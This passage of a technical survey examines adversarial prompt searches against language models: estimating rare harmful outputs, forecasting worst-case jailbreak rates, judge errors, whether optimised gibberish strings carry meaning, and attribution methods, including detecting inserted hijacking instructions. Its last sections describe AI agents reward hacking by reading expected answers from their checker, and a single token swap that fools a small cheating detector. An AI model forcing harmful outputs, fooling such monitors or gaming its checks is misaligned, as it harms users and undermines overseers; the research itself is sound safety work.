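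Guided searches can miss strings that exist. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) set up cases in which they knew that a suitable input existed, and the best searches of the time failed to find it. They also used the search method of Jones and colleagues (2023) to try to make chat models produce toxic words. With up to 30 adjustable tokens after the question, it succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had been trained to avoid such output. Carlini and colleagues warned against concluding from those figures that Vicuna was fairly safe, and GCG, published later that year, proved very effective on it.

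### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Some methods try to estimate how often a model gives an output too rare to appear in a random sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several of these methods on small models with one, two or four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. To get reference values, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind through each model. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

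Their most accurate methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from a new distribution in which the target is more common, then corrects for having done so:

estimate = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × hit(x)

Here p(x) is the original probability of input x, q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, and hit(x) is 1 if the model produces the target and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose "Lisbon" is the model's top choice for one random input in a million. The tester finds a distribution in which "Lisbon" is the top choice for one input in ten, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times as likely as before. Each hit then counts as 1/100,000, and the average is 1/10 × 1/100,000, or one in a million.

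Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. One uses gradients to make helpful tokens more likely at each position, treating the positions as independent. The other adapts GCG into a random walk through possible inputs, which can account for combinations of tokens. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both depend on the search reaching the inputs responsible for most of the target's probability. If it finds none of them, the estimate is zero.

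A third method estimates the target's probability without needing an input that produces it. It records the model's final activations for 65,536 random inputs and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target and one containing everything else. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples, and counts how many would produce the target. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling. To show why such methods could still be useful, Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy because hashes behave like random numbers.

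The researchers developed the methods on four of the eight kinds of input and kept the other four for a final test, where the results were similar. The reported accuracy still somewhat overstates what an auditor could achieve, because the researchers adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known probabilities of other tokens. An auditor wouldn't have those probabilities.

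*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, even though every target was known to occur. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. The paper's own method reaches the target through a series of easier steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of one in a million. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also works on activations, and some of those it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

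The reference values are uncertain too. An output with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%. All these results are for single tokens in models with at most four layers, so it is unclear how accurate the methods would be for whole answers from a large model.

### Forecasting from the highest rates observed

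*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses a sample of prompts that resemble real use to predict how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behaviour. For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability p, the rate at which the model's answers show the behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in the larger set.

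On this line, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt has a probability of 0.0001 in a set of 100 and 0.001 in a set of 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase takes it to 5.18, so the forecast probability is 0.0056 for 10,000 prompts, and by the same step it is 0.021 for 100,000.

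The method assumes that the tail of the scores has this shape, which extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. It also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Because the line is fitted to ten points, a few unusual prompts can change the forecast a lot.

The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts asking for dangerous information to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

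Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because sampling enough answers would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They drew answers from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often, then corrected for the alteration as in importance sampling. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But they split the wordings at random, so nearly every original request had wordings in both groups. The test therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but provides less evidence about new requests.

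None of these forecasts covers an attacker who runs a search, because optimised strings don't come from the same distribution as ordinary prompts.

### Which outputs a short prompt can reach

Bhargava and colleagues borrow the idea of reachability from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system with an input signal. An output is reachable from a given text if adding some string of up to k tokens makes the model produce it. They measure how controllable a model is by the share of test cases in which the desired output is unreachable.

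A theorem limits what added tokens can do in a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that combines information from all the tokens. The existing text may push the layer's result away from the desired output, and the added tokens have to cancel that push. Each added token can contribute at most γ, which depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the largest allowed input. If the unwanted push is larger than k × γ, no string of k tokens can produce the desired output. For example, if the push is 4 and γ is 0.5, seven tokens are too few. Eight might be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem doesn't cover a full model, which has many such layers with other computations between them.

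"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" had to rely on search to find strings that made full models output a target token. Its success rates of at least 97% and 85% were for tokens that were fairly natural continuations. When targets were chosen evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, the search reached only 46% on Falcon-7b with up to 10 added tokens. Among the targets it reached, unlikely tokens needed about as many added tokens as likely ones. The search did not establish whether the other 54% can be reached.

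Knowing that an output is reachable doesn't tell us how likely it is in ordinary use, because a single string that produces it is enough to make it reachable. Falcon-7b has about 10^48 possible strings of 10 tokens. An output counts as reachable whether one of them produces it or half of them do, but if only one does, no user would see that output by accident. The experiments also controlled only the next token, and the model can still continue in many ways after it.

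Results are very different when the inputs resemble a conversation. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gemma3-4B received ordinary corrections asking it to make a text more or less formal. After five turns, the model had still not reached most of the range of formality. The paper calls that region provably unreachable, which is too strong. The guarantee comes from the kind of sampling formula that Cheng and colleagues use and allows for missed outputs with a probability below p. It also covers only the kinds of correction sampled, so an optimised string might still reach the rest of the range.

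### Noise in the measurements

One answer per prompt is a poor measure of what a model will do. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 requests that the models should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A tester who compares one answer to a prompt containing a string with one answer to the same prompt without it can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the string.

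Always choosing the most likely token doesn't remove all the randomness. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions matters. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Models usually calculate with less precision, and a server may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer can then be completely different.

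This kind of noise also misleads a search. If 512 candidates are equally good and the noise in the loss has a standard deviation of 0.05, the one with the best score will look about 0.15 better than average. The tester should rescore the winner and the baseline several times, alternating between them so that any drift in the service affects both.

The wording and format of the prompt can matter more than either kind of randomness. In the rewording experiment of Angell and colleagues, one request had about a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, while the worst of its 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. That rewording was ordinary English that a user might well write. A string that multiplies a small probability by 100 may therefore have no more effect than an ordinary rewording. Comparing the string with ordinary rewordings, as well as random controls, would show whether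 its effect is unusual.

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 520 harmful requests. They added or removed three parts of the prompt: a reminder to behave well, an instruction about how to begin the answer, and an attack. Even small changes to the prompt significantly changed the success rate. Only 10% of the 40 safety-testing papers they reviewed used statistical methods to analyse success rates more closely.

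One attack made 100 random variations of each request and kept the most harmful answer. This is realistic, since an attacker can keep trying, but the fair baseline is the most harmful of 100 answers to the unchanged request. A behaviour with a 5% chance per answer will appear at least once in 100 answers 99.4% of the time.

Most large tests also use a program or another model to judge the answers, and judges make mistakes. If the true rate of the behaviour is r, the judge catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the measured rate is

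s × r + f × (1 − r)

If 1% of answers are real successes, and a grader flags 90% of those and 4% of the rest, the measured success rate is 4.9%, and about four-fifths of the flagged answers are mistakes. A simple keyword check can also flag failures, such as by counting "I won't say Lisbon" as a success for the target "Lisbon".

Rare mistakes add up over many samples. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. Some of the increase that Angell and colleagues found may therefore be due to their judge. If its mistakes were spread evenly, Olmo-3-7B's 17.9% would imply a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000. That rate is too low to explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, although the judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

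Selection makes judge errors worse, because a search that relies on a judge will also favour strings that the judge scores too highly. For example, a string that makes the model produce garbled text may score well only because the judge handles such text badly. Machado and colleagues got similar results from a second judge and also compared their main judge with human raters. A second judge may make the same mistakes as the first, so somebody should also read the answers the model gave with the winning string in the held-out test.

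## Experiments on whether nonsense strings carry meaning

A search often returns a string that looks like gibberish but reliably makes the model produce the target output. One explanation is that the string contains pieces of relevant words, foreign translations or bits of formatting that the model learned to connect with the target, and the model may respond to these much as it responds to ordinary text. The best evidence for this is that some strings also work on models with different weights, vocabularies and training data, which would be unlikely if their effect on the first model were an accident.

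The other explanation is that the strings work by accident. Training shapes a model's behaviour on text that resembles the training data, and almost no random string does. The model still produces some output for each string, so a long enough search may find one that produces the target. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^450 strings of 100 tokens but only about 10^68 possible outputs of 15 tokens. Even if a model matched outputs to strings at random, more than 10^380 strings would produce each output, so the existence of a working string is not evidence of hidden meaning.

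### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that could stand in for ordinary prompts. They had a model write 100 answers to a prompt, then used greedy coordinate gradient to find a string that made those answers as probable as possible. They measured the remaining difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, estimated here as

average over the answers of [log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | string)]

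A divergence of zero means that the prompt and the string lead to the same answers with the same probabilities. For a request to describe how stars form, the best string had a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4 also read the 100 answers and guessed the prompt. Its guess, a normal English question about the creation of new stars, had a divergence of 16.3. In natural logarithms, these values mean that a typical answer was about 80 times less probable after the string than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These ratios are for whole answers, so the difference per token is much smaller.

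The strings, which the researchers called evil twins, also worked on other models. The team took 100 strings found on Vicuna, gave them to other models, and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 of the strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself.

This is weaker evidence of hidden meaning than it seems, because all 100 strings began as GPT-4's readable guesses. The search then altered them, but several of the printed examples still contain the main phrase of the original prompt, such as "aerate soil", and a model could give a reasonable answer from that phrase alone. Melamed and colleagues also tried strings that started from arbitrary tokens, on Pythia models of different sizes. These strings transferred well from larger models to smaller ones and less well in the other direction.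 But all Pythia models learned from the same data in the same order, so the strings could also transfer because of quirks the models share from training.

To test whether the odd-looking tokens mattered, the team replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. This usually changed the output more for the evil twins than for the original prompts. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 strings that made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular sentence. They first deleted every token that could be removed without changing the output, then tried 10,000 common tokens in each remaining position. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Where only a few substitutes worked, they tended to be related in meaning to the original token, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

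Some substitutions changed the output in sensible ways. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the model's sentence. But only about 3% of the substitutions changed exactly one word of the output. Among these, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word than to the old one in 59% of cases, modestly more than the 48% for the token it replaced.

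Ordinary text behaved similarly. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted an average of 61% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages without changing how the model continued them, though the remaining text was often ungrammatical. Shuffling the remaining tokens ruined the output for both kinds of prompt. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), cutting pieces out of ordinary example prompts produced unnatural text that performed as well as prompts from earlier search methods.

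### Strings for a chosen sentence

Searches that start from a readable guess give little evidence of what a search would find without one. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used greedy coordinate gradient, starting from 20 exclamation marks, to search for strings that would make four chat models produce 800 chosen texts. On LLaMA2-7B, the search succeeded for 40% of Wikipedia sentences, 29% of news headlines, 20% of sentences from company emails and 55% of harmful sentences. When the targets were random tokens, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

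The strings often contained clues to the kind of text the model was supposed to produce. Those for Wikipedia sentences frequently included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in the targets. On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens came from the target, and strings with more of them were not significantly more successful. This suggests that the search used associations the model had learned, as well as words copied from the target.

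An experiment on a version of LLaMA2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books supports the same conclusion. The search could make the original model produce 66% of 60 sentences about the books, but the altered model only 36%. If the strings worked without using the model's knowledge, the drop should have been smaller. However, the altered model also assigned the sentences lower probability to begin with, which makes any search harder. The same problem limits what the failures on random targets can show.

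Other results fit the accident explanation better. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful strings, and removing the punctuation broke 97% of them. Harmful sentences were no harder to produce than harmless ones, which Cherepanova and Zou took as a sign that safety training had not covered such inputs. The harmful sentences were among the more predictable, which may partly explain their high success rate.

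### Unnatural versions of invented facts

Making a model repeat a sentence doesn't show that it can use the information in a string. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested this by asking questions about the content. They first turned ordinary sentences into strings that look like gibberish:

1. Shuffle the words of the sentence and insert exclamation marks at random.
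2. Use gradients from two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, to propose single-token swaps.
3. Score each candidate by how probable it makes the original sentence when the models have to reconstruct it, adding up the scores from both models.
4. Keep the best candidate and repeat.

The researchers then gave the strings to models along with questions in plain English. For one test, they had GPT-3.5 invent facts about fictional companies and people, so that no model could know the answers from training. A typical fact was that a company called EcoGardens had launched a sustainable packaging initiative. For the other, they chose 100 fairly easy arithmetic word problems.

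The control was the shuffled words and exclamation marks from step 1, before any search. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Facts: original | Facts: found string | Facts: shuffled | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: found string | Arithmetic: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two search models | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
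| Llama-3-70B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Average of five models not used in the search | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

On the five models not used in the search, the strings it found closed 59% of the performance gap between shuffled and original text for the invented facts, and 44% for arithmetic. This is good evidence that the search added or restored something that different models can use.

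The arithmetic result is more convincing than the result on invented facts, because some of the questions about invented facts repeat most of the original sentence. One asks which company launched the packaging initiative, and a model can answer it by copying the only company name in the string. In the arithmetic problems, the model has to work out which number belongs to which object.

The scores also depend on the format. When the researchers sent the string in one message and the question in the next, the five models averaged 0.51 on the arithmetic strings and 0.33 on the shuffled words, which narrowed the gap from 27 percentage points to 18. Llama-3-8B's score on the found strings fell from 0.50 to 0.40, although its score on the original problems rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

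### How much comes from the original words

Every string in this experiment started with all the words of the original sentence, and nothing in the search favored removing the useful ones. In one printed example, a problem about starfish and their arms, the final string still contains every original word and number, mixed with code fragments and unrelated words. A patient person who was told the question could probably solve the problem from this string too.

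The shuffled control rules out the simplest explanation, that the words alone are enough in any order. But it uses only one random order, whereas the search tested many strings and kept the best. The search may have helped mainly by moving related words closer together. A better control would search as extensively through different orders of the original words, without adding new tokens.

The search sometimes adds meaningful words that were not in the original sentence. The found version of the EcoGardens sentence contains the French "nouvelles" where the original had "new", and "packstoff", German for packaging material, where it had "packaging". Shuffling English words can't produce these, so they are evidence that the search found other ways to express parts of the sentence, though a reader who knows French and German would hardly call them gibberish.

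Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep some of the original tokens. When they banned those tokens and started the search without them, the results were much worse. This suggests that much of the strings' effect comes from the original words, although a better search might find more alternatives.

The researchers also tried a control that kept only the 70% of tokens with the most influence on the model. Llama-3-70B solved 24% of the arithmetic problems when given these shortened versions, compared with 75% when given the found strings. But deletion can make a problem impossible to solve. In the starfish example, it removed the number 14, which the answer depends on.

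Training on the strings gave further evidence that they contain usable information. The team took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replaced the instructions with unnatural versions, and trained three models on the result. On MixEval, a collection of questions from many tests, Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 after this training and 0.760 after training on the ordinary instructions. It scored 0.631 with empty instructions and 0.627 with random tokens. The differences were smaller for Gemma-2-9B, which scored 0.605 with either ordinary or unnatural instructions and 0.582 with empty ones. The team didn't train any model on shuffled words, so these results don't show whether the search was needed.

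In another run, models trained on unnatural arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new problems of the same kind, compared with 20.6% for models trained on ordinary problems. The strings therefore have regularities that a model can learn, though the models may simply have learned which sorts of fragments to ignore.

### Strings with no request in them

The accident explanation is easier to test with strings that start without any relevant words. In *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026), the whole user message is a string of 100 tokens, with no question or instruction. The researchers tried to make four older models with about 7 billion parameters begin an answer as if complying with a harmful request. A harmless equivalent would be a string that makes a model begin "Here is a recipe for lemon cake" without any mention of food in the message.

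The search uses simple random substitution. It starts with a string of exclamation marks and goes through the positions in order. At each step, it tries five random tokens in one position and keeps the best one if it improves the score. The budget of 100,000 evaluations allows about 1,000 tries per position, or roughly 3% of a 32,000-token vocabulary.

| Model | Targets reached, out of 50 | Success rate | Average evaluations in successful runs |
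|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 26 | 52% | 49,000 |
| Llama-2-7B | 31 | 62% | 34,000 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 64% | 38,000 |
| Mistral-7B | 45 | 90% | 18,000 |

The main result is that so crude a search works at all, which shows that such strings are common enough to find without gradients. But a run counted as a success if another model gave any response along the search path full marks for both harmfulness and coherence, so these rates don't describe the strings the search ended with. With so many responses per run, even a judge that rarely errs could make a failed run count as a success.

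The researchers also checked how closely the response to the final string matched the target opening. For all four models, the typical difference was close to zero. The strings can therefore force the chosen opening, whatever the judge's error rate. The model can still refuse after producing the opening, so a match doesn't show that it continues with harmful content. Retesting only the final strings would give a clearer success rate.

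Rando and Vaiter call these strings "natural backdoors", meaning inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour although nobody planted them. The name implies that training left specific hidden triggers for harmful behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show this because it has no harmless targets for comparison. If the same search could make a model begin a cake recipe just as easily, the result would show how easily any opening can be forced and would have no special connection to harm. This is a serious possibility, given the strings that *Talking Nonsense* found for Wikipedia sentences.

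These strings also show hints of meaning. Some responses included a safety disclaimer, and the researchers suggest that the strings had come to act like a carefully worded prompt. One printed string contains the Spanish word for a verb in its target. Ordinary words evidently make the search much easier, since Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 100% on the same targets with far fewer evaluations when they kept the request in the prompt and used a template designed for the purpose.

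### What high perplexity can show

Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_i log p(x_i | earlier tokens))

Using LLaMA2-7B, Cherepanova and Zou measured average log-perplexities of 11.73 for their adversarial strings, 11.56 for random tokens and 4.10 for ordinary prompts. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens would give a log-perplexity of 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,000. The model therefore assigned the adversarial strings about as low a probability as random tokens, and a lower one than uniform guessing would.

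The found strings had slightly more structure than random ones. The researchers measured how uncertain each token is given the one before it, and got 13.08 for the found strings, 13.35 for random tokens and 12.06 for ordinary prompts. Recurring tokens such as "wiki" may explain part of the difference.

Rando and Vaiter also found much higher perplexity in their strings than in ordinary text of the same length, and take this as evidence that the strings are natural backdoors. But their search picks replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and never checks whether the result is readable, so it would produce improbable strings whatever made them work. A planted trigger made of random tokens would also have high perplexity, as would a garbled translation of a sensible request. Perplexity can help a filter catch such strings, but it can't be used to tell why they work.

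Evidence about rare tokens needs similar caution. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared found strings with the training text of two small models and reported that the strings used rarer tokens than ordinary prompts did. They suggest that the models may have learned too little about these tokens, which could make them unusually influential. This would fit the accident explanation, but most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will pick many of them anyway. A comparison with random tokens would show whether the search favours rare ones.

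Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the gibberish comes from an omission in the usual score. The token-forcing loss counts only how probable the target is after the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the prompt most likely to have led to an answer also has to be probable itself:

P(prompt | answer) ∝ P(answer | prompt) × P(prompt)

Suppose a readable question gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.2, and a garbled string gives it 0.9. The usual search would choose the garbled string. If the model gives the question itself a probability of 10^−12 and the string 10^−50, the question's combined score is about 2 × 10^37 times higher.

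The researchers tested this with 371 questions and answers on a model with 1 billion parameters. Their method starts from a readable question and makes random edits, accepting or rejecting each according to the combined score. The resulting prompts were far more readable than those from greedy coordinate gradient and made the answers almost as probable as the original questions did. So a string can look strange because the search did not select for readability. The starting point also mattered, since greedy coordinate gradient still produced gibberish from a random start even with the combined score.

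Readable prompts can also work for reasons their wording doesn't reveal. In *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote instructions about things like tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that mentioned the task. On Qwen3.5-27B, the best of these instructions averaged 73% over seven tests, compared with 68% for a method that tailors its prompts to each test. On three smaller models, they scored slightly below the best alternative.

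However, the prompts were partly relevant, because they still included an instruction to answer the question directly. To make a model choose the first option, the researchers used prompts about being first, a kind of hint that a word filter doesn't remove.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

Both explanations can be right, each for different strings or for different parts of the same string. They make different predictions, which the table compares with the results so far.

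| Test | If the string carries meaning | If it works by accident | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the string on a model with different training | It often still works | It usually fails | Strings that started from relevant words often work |
| Replace a token with one of similar meaning | The output stays the same or changes to match | It does no better than an unrelated token | Similar tokens often work, but the tendency is modest |
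| Ask a question the search didn't use | The model can often answer | The model has nothing to draw on | Models answer many questions about the strings of Duan and colleagues |
| Ban the words of the original text | The search gets much harder | It makes little difference | Duan and colleagues got much worse results |

Most of the evidence that nonsense strings carry meaning comes from strings that started with relevant words. The junking strings started without any, but Rando and Vaiter tested each one only on the model they had found it for. Running those strings on the other three models, with random strings and harmless targets as controls, would be a direct test. If they worked only on the original model, and replacing their tokens with similar ones worked no better than using unrelated ones, that would be strong evidence that the strings work by accident. Transfer to other models would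 be harder to explain as an accident, especially if the models had different vocabularies and training data.

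## Experiments that trace the effect to tokens and pathways inside the model

Once a search has found a string that changes the output, a tester can look for the tokens responsible and for the route by which they affect the answer. The simplest test is to remove one part of the prompt and score the original answer again:

effect of a part = log P(answer | whole prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the part)

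Testing every part of a prompt takes one model run per part, plus one for the whole prompt, so testing each sentence of a 98-sentence text takes 99 runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduced the computation by running the tests on a smaller model, but the smaller the model, the less closely its results matched those of the original.

### Fitting weights to random removals

*ContextCite* removes random subsets of sentences instead of one sentence at a time. In each run, the program keeps or removes every sentence with equal probability. The simple model that it fits to the results has one weight per sentence:

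predicted log-odds = b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_d v_d

Here v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight w_i is the predicted rise in the answer's log-odds from including sentence i, and b is the prediction when every sentence is missing.

The 32 runs in the 98-sentence example would normally be far too few to fit a formula with 99 unknowns. The program therefore uses Lasso, a method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which was usually the case in the summaries and answers the researchers examined.

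The researchers tested the weights by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. Weights from 32 runs matched or beat the alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time. Another alternative, ranking sentences by the attention they received, worked almost as well on Llama-3-8B but badly on Phi-3-mini, so attention alone is not a reliable measure of influence.

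The method can also find a malicious string in a long document. The researchers inserted instructions meant to take over the model's answer, some written by people and some found by a search. When these instructions succeeded, the inserted text got the highest weight more than 95% of the time.

Finding which tokens within the string matter is harder. If a string works only when five particular tokens are all present, random removal keeps all five in about one run in 32. If it needs 20 tokens, random removal keeps them all in about one run in a million, so the string will almost never work during the test. This problem is realistic, since removing or replacing a single token broke most of the strings Cherepanova and Zou found. To avoid it, a tester can treat the whole string as one part or remove only a few of its tokens at a time.

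### Words that act together

Removing one part at a time can also miss important words. Suppose a prompt says that somebody lives in Portugal and has a Portuguese passport, then asks for the capital of that person's country. Either "Portugal" or "Portuguese" is enough for the model to answer "Lisbon". The table shows invented log-odds for the four possible prompts.

| Words left in the prompt | Log-odds of "Lisbon" | Probability |
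|---|---|---|
| "Portugal" and "Portuguese" | 4 | 0.98 |
| "Portugal" only | 4 | 0.98 |
| "Portuguese" only | 4 | 0.98 |
| Neither | −4 | 0.02 |

Removing both words changes the answer, but removing either one alone does not. A tester who removed only one word at a time would measure an effect of zero for each and conclude that neither mattered.

The formula with one weight per word does better. Fitted to all four rows, it gives each word a weight of 4 and sets b to −2, which correctly shows that both words matter. But it predicts log-odds of 2 when one word is missing, whereas the true value is 4. An exact fit needs another term for the pair:

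log-odds = −4 + 8a + 8c − 8ac

Here a is 1 if "Portugal" is present and c is 1 if "Portuguese" is present. The pair term is negative because the second word adds nothing once the first is present. A positive pair term would mean that the words have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

In practice, redundant text makes it harder to tell which parts of an input matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models on documents that repeat the same fact in several places. For 41% to 56% of the items, hiding one region made it seem unnecessary, although removing every copy of the fact changed the answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) added redundant text on purpose and also found that methods that score each part separately fail.

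Testing every group of words in a prompt is impractical because there are too many. A prompt of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assuming that only a few groups matter. Its program hides many different sets of words, chosen using patterns from the codes that correct errors in digital messages. Each important group makes the score rise and fall in its own pattern, which the program uses to identify the group.

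For the example above, the program's measure of the pair effect is

¼ × [f(both) − f("Portugal" only) − f("Portuguese" only) + f(neither)] = ¼ × (4 − 4 − 4 − 4) = −2

where f is the log-odds of "Lisbon". The result would be zero if the two words' effects simply added up. It is a quarter of the −8 in the exact formula because the method uses a different scale.

SPEX can search about 1,000 inputs for groups that jointly affect the output, while earlier methods could handle about 20. With 100 inputs, it needs roughly 20,000 model runs to find groups of up to five. It can fail if the output depends on many groups.

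In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They found that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. In tests on film reviews and image captions, removing one member of an important group left a smaller group that was also important more than 80% of the time. Their program therefore trains decision trees, which build up combinations one part at a time, to predict the model's output from the words left in the prompt. It then extracts the important groups from the trees.

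In one case, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle about diverting a runaway trolley to save five people. Their trolley was heading away from the people, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. A method that scores words separately attributed the error mainly to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found that the combination of both uses of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" contributed to the error. The researchers suggest that these words led the model to answer the famous version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of one example, and they did not test it by rewriting the puzzle without those words.

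### Removal compared with adversarial replacement

Removing part of a prompt measures how much the model relies on it, while replacing that part measures how far something new can change the output. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, used both methods on one small detector model, with very different results. The detector reads the record of an AI agent's work on a task and estimates the probability that the agent cheated, for example by reading the expected answers from the program that checks its work.

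In the removal test, the researchers deleted each of the agent's actions in turn and measured the change in the detector's score. In records of cheating, about 54% of the total change came from actions in the first fifth of the record, where agents often inspected the checking program. The researchers note that this test can't detect interactions between actions. If two actions each reveal the cheating, deleting either one may leave the score unchanged, as in the Portugal example.

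They also compared these deletions with random ones, measuring accuracy as the chance that the detector scores a record of cheating higher than an honest one. Deleting the most influential action from each record lowered accuracy from 0.965 to 0.916, while deleting a random action lowered it only to 0.962. The removal scores had therefore identified actions that the detector relied on.

The researchers then gave the shortened records to GPT-5.4, which judges cheating by reading them. Deleting the most influential action lowered its accuracy from 0.951 to 0.939, and deleting a random action lowered it to 0.943. They conclude that the detector and GPT-5.4 use the same signal, but these results are weak evidence for that. The gap between chosen and random deletions was never more than 0.019, and it disappeared when they deleted five actions.

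In another removal test, on a larger set of records, the detector's accuracy fell from 0.947 to 0.621 when the researchers removed the agents' written reasoning. A new detector trained without the reasoning reached 0.763, so the agents' actions contained more evidence of cheating than the original detector, which relied on the reasoning, had learned to use.

For the replacement test, the researchers searched for short token sequences with extreme scores, using gradients to propose swaps. They started with a sequence the search had built to look honest, which had a cheating probability of 0.003. Swapping one token raised the probability to 0.877, an increase of 7.8 in log-odds.

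The swap shows that changing one token can almost reverse the detector's verdict on some input. Because the starting sequence was artificial and short, the result doesn't show that any single token has this much influence in a real record. It also doesn't show that the new token is typical of cheating, and without random swaps for comparison, it is unclear how unusual the result is for such a sequence. The detector has only 14 million parameters, and the researchers list its sensitivity to single tokens as a weakness to fix.

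### Random swaps at the same positions

An adversarial swap removes a token from the prompt and inserts one chosen for its effect. The damage may come mostly from losing the old token, in which case almost any replacement would have worked. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *How Perturbations Propagate* by pairing every adversarial swap with a random swap at the same position.

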